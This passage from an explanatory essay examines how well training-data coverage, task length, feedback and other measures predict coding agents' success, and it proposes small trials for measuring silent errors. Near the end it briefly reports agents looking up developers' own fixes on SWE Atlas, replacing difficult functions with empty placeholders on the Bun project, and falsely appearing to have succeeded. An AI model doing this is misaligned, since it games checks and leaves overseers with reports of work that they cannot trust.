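The agent did best where an error message showed what was wrong. Preparing data took much more work than the other steps, which probably explains part of the agent's low score on that step. But configuring an experiment took only slightly more code than fixing an error, and the agent did far worse at it. A wrong setting often produces no error message. The agents commonly skipped reading the project's code and invented options that it didn't have, such as one for limiting the number of examples.

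*SUPER* has no matching tasks from popular repositories, so it can't show how much the projects' obscurity contributed to the scores. It also made tasks harder on purpose by asking for datasets that the original code didn't support. GPT-4o is now more than two years old, and the scores show what agents could do in 2024.

The evidence for the second failure is one person's account. In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that agents had been little help with nanochat, a compact program he had just published for training and running a small chatbot. He thought they were good at the sort of code that appears often online, but not at "code that has never been written before". For example, he had written his own routine for keeping several processors in step during training, but the models kept trying to use the standard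 component from PyTorch, the library he was working with.

Karpathy's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that the techniques in nanochat were in published papers and perhaps in public code. Karpathy replied that the models half knew them but couldn't fit them into his program, which had its own style and assumptions. That makes nanochat a strange example of poor documentation, because thousands of public programs train language models with PyTorch, and the trouble came from how many of them do it the standard way. It could just as well go in the top row of the table, among the documented failures.

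Karpathy also said he had relied on agents more for one part of nanochat, a faster Rust version of the component that splits text into tokens. He didn't know Rust well, but he had a Python version that he fully understood and tests to compare the two. The Bun project was similar but larger, and it also used Rust.

A few months later, Karpathy had changed his mind about agents. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December". He was writing about programming in general, so this doesn't show that agents had become good at unusual code like nanochat. In March 2026, he released autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly edits a cut-down version of nanochat's training code, trains a model for five minutes and keeps the change if the model improves. The agent doesn't have to share Karpathy's ideas about style, because it judges each change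 by the model's score.

### Games and problems without a published solution

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to a task with no documentation. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) introduced it as a set of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error. The foundation doesn't publish the games it uses for official scores, so no guide to them exists, yet people can solve all of them. The best model in March 2026 scored 0.50%. By September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%.

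This is a serious problem for the simple version of the rule. The March games were no better documented in September, yet the score rose more than a hundredfold. Agents must therefore be able to succeed at some tasks for which nobody has published a solution, a near copy or even a manual.

But even when games are missing from the web, post-training may include similar ones. Games can be scored automatically, so a company can write hundreds of small games with hidden rules and let a model practise on them. Keeping the official games secret prevents a model from memorising them, but not from learning how games of this kind tend to work. Outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from such practice and how much from a general improvement in exploring and remembering. Testing the same models on a new kind of game with an unannounced format would help separate these effects.

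The harness also affects the score. The 62.7% comes from a harness that is the same for every company's model. In a harness with features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. For coding agents, the choice of harness has come to matter less. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared pairs of harnesses, each pair running the same Claude model, and the gap between their scores on SWE-bench Verified shrank from 19.4 points to 3.8 and then to 0.9 over three generations of models. A strong model may need less help from its harness to fix a bug in Django than to keep track of what it has learned about a game it has never seen.

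When an AI system solves an open problem in mathematics, it may not be succeeding without documentation, because it is hard to establish that a problem has no published solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had actually found existing papers that solved them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he knew of no solution. Since then, AI systems have proved a few Erdős problems for which nobody has found an earlier solution. Even those proofs may be new combinations of published methods that the training data covers well.

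### Length, feedback, standards and practice

The length of a task doesn't separate the successes from the failures. The compiler took two weeks and the port 11 days, while the 12 small fixes needed no more than ten lines each. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task and found that successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 actions against 39.6 for failed runs, so the extra actions probably helped. Each of the 19 agents still took more actions on the tasks it failed than on those it solved, because hard tasks produce long runs. Agents that read more code before their first edit and spent more of their run testing had higher success rates, although these agents often also had the newest models.

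A task's length hurts performance most when mistakes go unnoticed and later work builds on them. Both big projects were made up of thousands of small pieces, each with its own check, such as a compiler or a test. *SUPER*'s tasks were far shorter, but a wrong setting early on could spoil the result without anyone noticing.

The quality of feedback comes closer to separating the cases. Test suites, GCC and Bun's old behaviour exposed the agents' errors, including ones they had not suspected. On the 12 small fixes and METR's tasks, agents could run their own tests, but those covered only what they had thought of. According to Mehtiyev and Assunção, the wrong fixes generally passed the agents' own tests. NetHack is an awkward exception because the game responds to every move, but a bad decision may have no visible consequences for hundreds of moves. Good feedback isn't sufficient either, since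 the models that scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 in March got the same responses from the games as GPT-6 Astra did in September.

Unwritten standards affect whether a case fits the rule or breaks it. Carlini writes that the compiler isn't yet a replacement for a real one and that its Rust code is well below what an expert would produce. The compiler is the most famous documented success, but it would probably count as a failure if compiler engineers had to decide whether to adopt it, as METR did with its agent's changes. Bun passed a test of that kind, helped by the fact that each Rust file followed a Zig file the maintainers already knew. The agents could learn the project's style as well as its behaviour from the old code.

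Practice is the hardest of the four to observe. It could explain why a newer model succeeds where an older one failed, since the public text about compilers hardly changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and published COBOL hardly changed between the two models in MultiLangBench. But as Wei argues, tasks with reliable feedback are also the easiest to practise on, so success at one of them could come from the feedback, the practice or both.

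The Idris experiment shows that feedback can help an agent without further training. GPT-5.4's success in Brainfuck, a language that companies have little reason to train for, suggests that an agent doesn't always need practice in a particular kind of task to do it well. ARC-AGI-3 can't support that conclusion, because it is a famous test and every leading company has reason to train for a high score on it.

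## Predicting which tasks an agent can be trusted with

Knowing how well training data covers a task helps someone decide whether to give it to an agent only if it improves their forecast of whether the agent will succeed. A large test on models from early 2025 and before suggests that it improves the forecast very little once you know what else the task demands. Results from similar tasks help more. Whether to trust the agent also depends on whether anyone would notice a failure and how much damage it would do.

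### How much rarity adds to a forecast

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed ADeLe, a method that rates a task on 18 scales and compares the ratings with what a model can do. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. Most cover a kind of reasoning or knowledge. For example, a puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that another person has moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with quantities.

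Two of the scales cover things that make a task harder without calling for a different ability. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to complete the task. Atypicality is how uncommon the task is, or how unlikely it is to have appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in tests. This makes it the method's closest measure of training-data coverage. Zhou and colleagues also record how hard each question is to answer by guessing, which makes 19 ratings in all.

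GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on the written scales, and its ratings of a sample agreed well with those of five people. Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 models on the questions. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. For example, Llama-3.1-405B's ability in natural science is 4.3, so it should usually answer level 3 questions correctly and get most level 5 questions wrong.

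Comparing abilities with demands can explain a failure as well as predict it. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because it falls short on the second scale. For their main forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical model on each language model's past results to estimate its chance of success from the 19 ratings together.

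The usual score for such forecasts is AUROC, the probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table averages AUROC over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Ratings used | New questions from known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
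| All except atypicality, volume and guessing | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Only atypicality, volume and guessing | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Leaving out atypicality, volume and guessing together lowers the score by less than 0.02 in every column. The 2025 preprint doesn't report the effect of leaving out atypicality alone, but it is unlikely to be larger than the combined effect. Atypicality also isn't among the six ratings that contribute most, which include knowledge of mathematics and computing, logical reasoning, and how much a question requires a model to recognise the limits of its knowledge.

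Coverage could still matter more than these figures suggest. Atypical questions also tend to rate highly on other scales, so a forecast can capture much of the effect of rarity from those scales. The atypicality rating is GPT-4o's estimate of how common a question is, and nobody checked it against a count of documents. Every question came from a benchmark, so none was as obscure as a question about one company's deployment tool.

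The forecasts were well calibrated, with predicted and actual success rates on new tasks differing by about two percentage points on average. But the ranking, which AUROC measures, was less reliable for stronger models on unfamiliar benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, AUROC fell from 0.85 on new questions from known tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version that *Nature* published in 2026, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. It is unclear how this figure relates to the preprint, where predictions for GPT-4o have an AUROC of 0.88 on new questions from known tasks and 0.85 on new tasks. The 88% may be an AUROC rather than the share of forecasts that were correct. If it is that share, a fair baseline is always predicting success, which would have been right for 71% of GPT-4o's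 answers.

Few of the benchmarks involved anything like an agent's work. In a later article arguing that other researchers should adopt the method, the ADeLe Team acknowledges that the first version dates from March 2025, before the release of much more powerful models and agents.

### Forecasts for coding agents

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predicted the results of actual agents with a formula from the theory of exams. If m is the ability of the model, h is the contribution of the harness and d is the difficulty of the task, then

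P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + h − d)).

With made-up values of 1.2 for the model, 0.3 for the harness and 0.5 for the task's difficulty, m + h − d is 1 and the agent has a 73% chance of success. If the difficulty is 2.5 instead, the chance falls to 27%.

To estimate the difficulty of a task that no agent had tried, Ge and colleagues had a language model rate 15 of its properties, such as how easy the result is to verify and how much specialised knowledge the task needs. The table shows the AUROC of forecasts that used different amounts of information about each task.

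| Benchmark | Agents' average pass rates only | With the written request | With the request, code, tests and solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| GSO (making programs faster) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Forecasts based only on each agent's average pass rate score well above 0.5 because these figures pool many agents. Such a forecast ranks many successes above failures by favouring strong agents, even though it treats every task alike. For a single agent, it would score exactly 0.5. The figures therefore aren't comparable with those of Zhou and colleagues, who made separate forecasts for each model.

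Someone about to give an agent a new task doesn't have the solution and often has no tests. Forecasts based only on the written request beat average pass rates by about 0.06 on three benchmarks and did not beat them on GSO. Tests and solutions may also improve forecasts in part by revealing faults in the benchmark, which don't matter to users. In the Pylint task, for example, a test requires a function name that the request never mentions. Most agents will fail such a task, and anyone who reads the test can predict this.

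Past results on the same task were more informative. The share of other agents that had solved a task predicted a new agent's success on SWE-bench Verified with an AUROC of 0.85, and adding information about the agent's model and harness raised this to 0.93. When the forecast had no past results from a benchmark, the AUROC was only 0.70 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 for GSO. The owners of an internal tool also lack past results, unless they run some agents on it themselves.

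### Task length and messiness

METR's time horizon uses a much simpler predictor, the time a skilled person needs for the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) fitted a curve relating each agent's success rate to the logarithm of this time. *Bridge* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) found that difficulty in the exam formula also rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, as Ge and colleagues note. Going from one hour to two therefore adds about as much difficulty as going from one minute to two.

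Task length alone doesn't distinguish a two-hour task in Python from a two-hour task in a company's internal deployment tool. Length also depends on whose time you measure. The tool's author might swap two settings in five minutes, while a new employee might need two days to find out that the order matters. The new employee's time is probably the better guide for an agent, because neither has read the email thread that explains the order.

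METR also scored some of its tasks for "messiness", counting features such as an environment that changes while the agent works, limited resources and mistakes that the agent can't undo. Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict. A live deployment is messy in this sense even if its documentation is excellent, so poor results there wouldn't necessarily come from thin training-data coverage.

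The ADeLe Team argues that any single measure, including task length, has limited predictive power and that adding other abilities substantially improves forecasts. The team is promoting its own method, but the figures for new tasks support it. On those tasks, the 16 scales for reasoning and knowledge predicted results much better than atypicality, volume and guessing did.

### An agent's record and its stated confidence

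An agent's past results can also help predict which new tasks it will complete. Sarukkai and colleagues built a GPT-4o-mini agent that improved by collecting its successful runs, and used its results on practice tasks to predict its success on new ones. For each new task, the forecast used only the task's wording and what the agent could see at the start. On database questions, the forecast's AUROC rose from 0.60 after 100 tasks to 0.77 after 800. In Wordcraft, it rose from 0.50, no better than chance, after 100 tasks to 0.71 after 4,000.

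ALFWorld, the simulated house, was left out because task difficulty there depends on the layout, which the agent can't see at first. The deployment tool has a similar problem, since a request to change a setting looks the same whether or not the setting's position in the file matters. Even 100 runs is more than most people would pay for before using an agent once, so this kind of forecast is mainly useful for repeated work.

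Asking the model how likely it is to succeed takes much less work. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports an experiment in which Llama, GPT and Claude models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying it. All were overconfident. Newer Claude models tended to be less overconfident than older ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. The experiment excluded hidden reasoning because it could have let a model solve the task before giving its estimate.

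An overconfident model can still rank tasks by how likely it is to complete them. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested small agents in ALFWorld that had not been specially trained to estimate their chances of success. Their confidence in the first few steps separated tasks they tended to complete from tasks they tended to fail, with an AUROC of about 0.83. But when an agent attempted the same task several times, its early confidence poorly predicted which attempts would fail, with an AUROC of 0.61 in one set of results and 0.46 in another.

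Over whole runs, the agents' confidence predicted, with an AUROC of about 0.65, which attempts at a task would fail. A rule that only counted steps did better, scoring 0.75 and 0.68. This makes sense because successful runs end early, so an agent still working after many steps is more likely to fail.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) raises the same problem for systems that predict failure by monitoring an agent's run. Forecasts based only on properties of the task reach 0.84 on SWE-bench Verified, within the range reported for these systems, so the systems may mostly be detecting hard tasks. Detecting hard tasks is enough for deciding which tasks to hand over, but not for deciding when to stop a run that has gone wrong.

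A language model's internal activity may predict its success better than its stated confidence does. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that simple statistical models can use this activity to predict success on mathematics and coding questions before the language model writes anything. But users of closed models can't see this activity, and the tests used single questions, so the method isn't yet suitable for deciding which tasks to give an agent.

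### Why one success is a poor guide to another

Most people use none of these methods. They see an agent do something impressive and assume it can do other things that seem easier. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people make such inferences across 79 tasks. A language-processing model could predict how people generalised. But people's expectations didn't match how language models behave, and more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, especially when mistakes had serious consequences.

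A better model can produce a higher share of wrong results if its users give it harder tasks. Suppose an older model gets 96% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones right, while a newer model gets 98% and 80%. People have seen the older model fail at hard tasks, so they give it only easy ones, and 4% of its results are wrong. After seeing the newer model succeed at a few hard tasks, they give it equal numbers of easy and hard ones, and 11% of its results are wrong.

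Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment by Carlini in which people did only slightly better than chance at predicting GPT-4's performance, and earlier work led by Zhou in which people's predictions became less reliable as AI systems became more capable. These studies involved questions to language models, and the performance of agents may be even harder to predict. Nineteen agents missed a three-line fix in Matplotlib, although a person who had watched an agent build a C compiler could reasonably expect it to manage such a fix.

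Under the coverage rule, people try to generalise better by checking whether a new task has as much public text about it as the one that went well. Following the rule would have made them wary of using agents for Brainfuck in early 2026, and would also have led them to trust agents with the Matplotlib fix.

### Errors that nobody notices

A 95% chance of success may be enough for a task whose failures are obvious but far too low for one whose failures are easy to miss. The risk depends partly on the rate of silent errors, which are failures that the user accepts as successes. This rate is the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that go unnoticed.

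Suppose an agent fails a familiar task 5% of the time, and half of those failures go unnoticed. Suppose it also fails an unfamiliar task 60% of the time, but a strict test catches all but 2% of those failures.

| | Familiar task | Unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that fail | 5% | 60% |
| Share of failures that go unnoticed | 50% | 2% |
| Silent errors per attempt | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Noticed failures per attempt | 2.5% | 58.8% |
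| Errors among accepted results | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The agent is far worse at the unfamiliar task, but an attempt at it is about half as likely to leave the user with an unnoticed error as an attempt at the familiar one. This advantage depends on the strict test. If more than about 4.2% of failures on the unfamiliar task went unnoticed, that task would produce more unnoticed errors than the familiar one. If 20% went unnoticed, 12% of attempts would end in an unnoticed error, nearly five times the rate for the familiar task.

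The order also reverses if the agent keeps trying until a result passes the check. Out of 100 attempts at the unfamiliar task, 40 succeed and 1.2 fail without anyone noticing, so 1.2 out of 41.2 accepted results are wrong, or 2.9%. For the familiar task, 2.5 out of 97.5 are wrong, or 2.6%. This assumes that each new attempt has the same chances as the first. Retrying produces more finished work, but each retry is another chance for a wrong result to pass the check.

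Which task is better to hand over also depends on how much time each kind of failure wastes. Suppose a noticed failure wastes one hour of an engineer's time and a silent error wastes 100 hours because it takes a service offline. The expected loss per attempt is then about 2.5 hours for the familiar task and 1.8 hours for the unfamiliar one, so the unfamiliar task is better to hand over. If a silent error wastes only 20 hours, the expected losses are about 0.5 and 0.8 hours, and the familiar task is better. The expected losses are equal when a silent error wastes about 43 times as much time as a noticed failure.

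Nobody seems to have measured how coverage affects the share of failures that go unnoticed, and more coverage could raise or lower that share. In some esoteric languages, most of GPT-5.4's programs didn't run, which is easy to notice, but the mistranslated line in Bun looked normal. People may also check familiar work less carefully. On the other hand, reviewers are less likely to recognise mistakes made with an unfamiliar tool.

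An agent's own report is not a safe substitute for checking its work. *From Language to Action* (2026) tested language models that controlled a simulated robot and decided when they had finished. Their judgments differed from the actual state of the simulated world enough to affect whether people could rely on such robots. Longer explanations may not help either. According to Zhou and colleagues, Steyvers and colleagues found that such explanations made people more confident in a model's answer whether or not it was correct.

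A second model can review an agent's work if it has the right information. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), which studies agents that falsely appear to have succeeded, gives language-model judges the record of a run and asks whether the agent completed its task. Some judges see only the record, while others also get the task's requirements and a list of expected actions. One set of instructions reminds the judge that a task that changes something requires calls that write data. If an agent had to pay a friend but only made calls that read the account, it can't have made the payment. A judge can catch this kind of error without specialised knowledge, but it can't check whether two settings are in the right order if the rule is only in an email it hasn't seen.

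Trust also depends on whether the agent stays within its instructions. Agents on SWE Atlas looked up the developers' own fixes, and agents on the Bun project replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. Thin training-data coverage was not the problem in either case. An agent that knows a system well may also know more ways around its restrictions, so a user has to check the agent's actions as well as the result. A correct result may also be unacceptable, as METR found when it reviewed code that had passed its tests.

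### A trial on the unfamiliar steps

Anyone considering an agent for a task can get a better answer than the rule of thumb gives by running a small trial:

1. List the steps of the task, including those that an experienced colleague would do without being asked.
2. Mark the steps that have no public examples, and any that look like a common procedure but work differently.
3. Run the agent on the marked steps several times, in a copy of the system where mistakes do no harm. Then run it on the whole task, because steps that work separately may fail together.
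4. Have someone who knows the right answer inspect every result, and count the errors that the usual checks would have missed. Check what else the agent changed.
5. Repeat the trial when the model or the harness changes.

For the deployment tool, the marked steps are writing the configuration in its private format and putting the settings in the right order. Whoever inspects the results has to know the right order, or they will count silent errors as successes.

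The evidence for marking steps by training-data coverage is mixed. Coverage predicted many failures of models that answered without tools in 2022 and 2023, but the ratings of Zhou and colleagues suggest it adds little to a forecast that already accounts for other demands. No published test seems to show that marking an agent's unfamiliar steps improves predictions of its success. Marking them is still a sensible way to decide what to test first, since it takes almost no effort and testing will show whether the concern was justified.

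There is better evidence for testing an agent on a small number of tasks. Ge and colleagues estimated the abilities of 30 combinations of model and harness on SWE-bench Verified. When they started with almost no information and chose tasks at random, results from about ten tasks gave as good an estimate as past results for the same model with other harnesses and the same harness with other models. After about 40 tasks, it hardly mattered how they had chosen the tasks or what they had known beforehand.

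A task gives the most information about an agent's ability when the outcome is uncertain. In Ge and colleagues' formula, the information from one task is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. That is 0.25 for an even chance and about 0.05 for a 95% chance, so one task with an even chance gives about as much information as five nearly certain ones. This is a good reason to focus a trial on steps where the agent might fail. But benchmark tasks share a format, while requests to one company's tool vary, so a trial on that tool may need more runs to cover the variation.

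Measuring silent errors takes far more runs than measuring failures. Thirty runs are easily enough to distinguish a task that fails 5% of the time from one that fails 60% of the time. But if the rate of silent errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 30 and p = 9.5%, that chance is 5%, so 30 runs without a silent error can't rule out a rate of 9% with 95% confidence. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2.5%, you'd need 119 runs without a silent error.

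Testing the checks separately takes less work. Someone can put mistakes into correct results and see how many the usual checks catch. If the checks miss 4 of 40 planted mistakes and the agent fails 20% of its runs, a rough estimate of the silent error rate is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. The estimate will be too low if the agent's real mistakes are harder to spot than the planted ones, so some of the planted mistakes should be plausible, such as two settings in the wrong order.

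The strongest case is for repeating the trial with each new model. Results can change greatly from one model to the next, as they did for the COBOL database engine, and Ge and colleagues' method can't make a forecast for a model it has no results for. A better model can also make more silent errors. If a new model fails the unfamiliar task 10% of the time instead of 60%, but 20% of its mistakes go unnoticed instead of 2% because they are subtler, the silent error rate rises from 1.2% to 2%.
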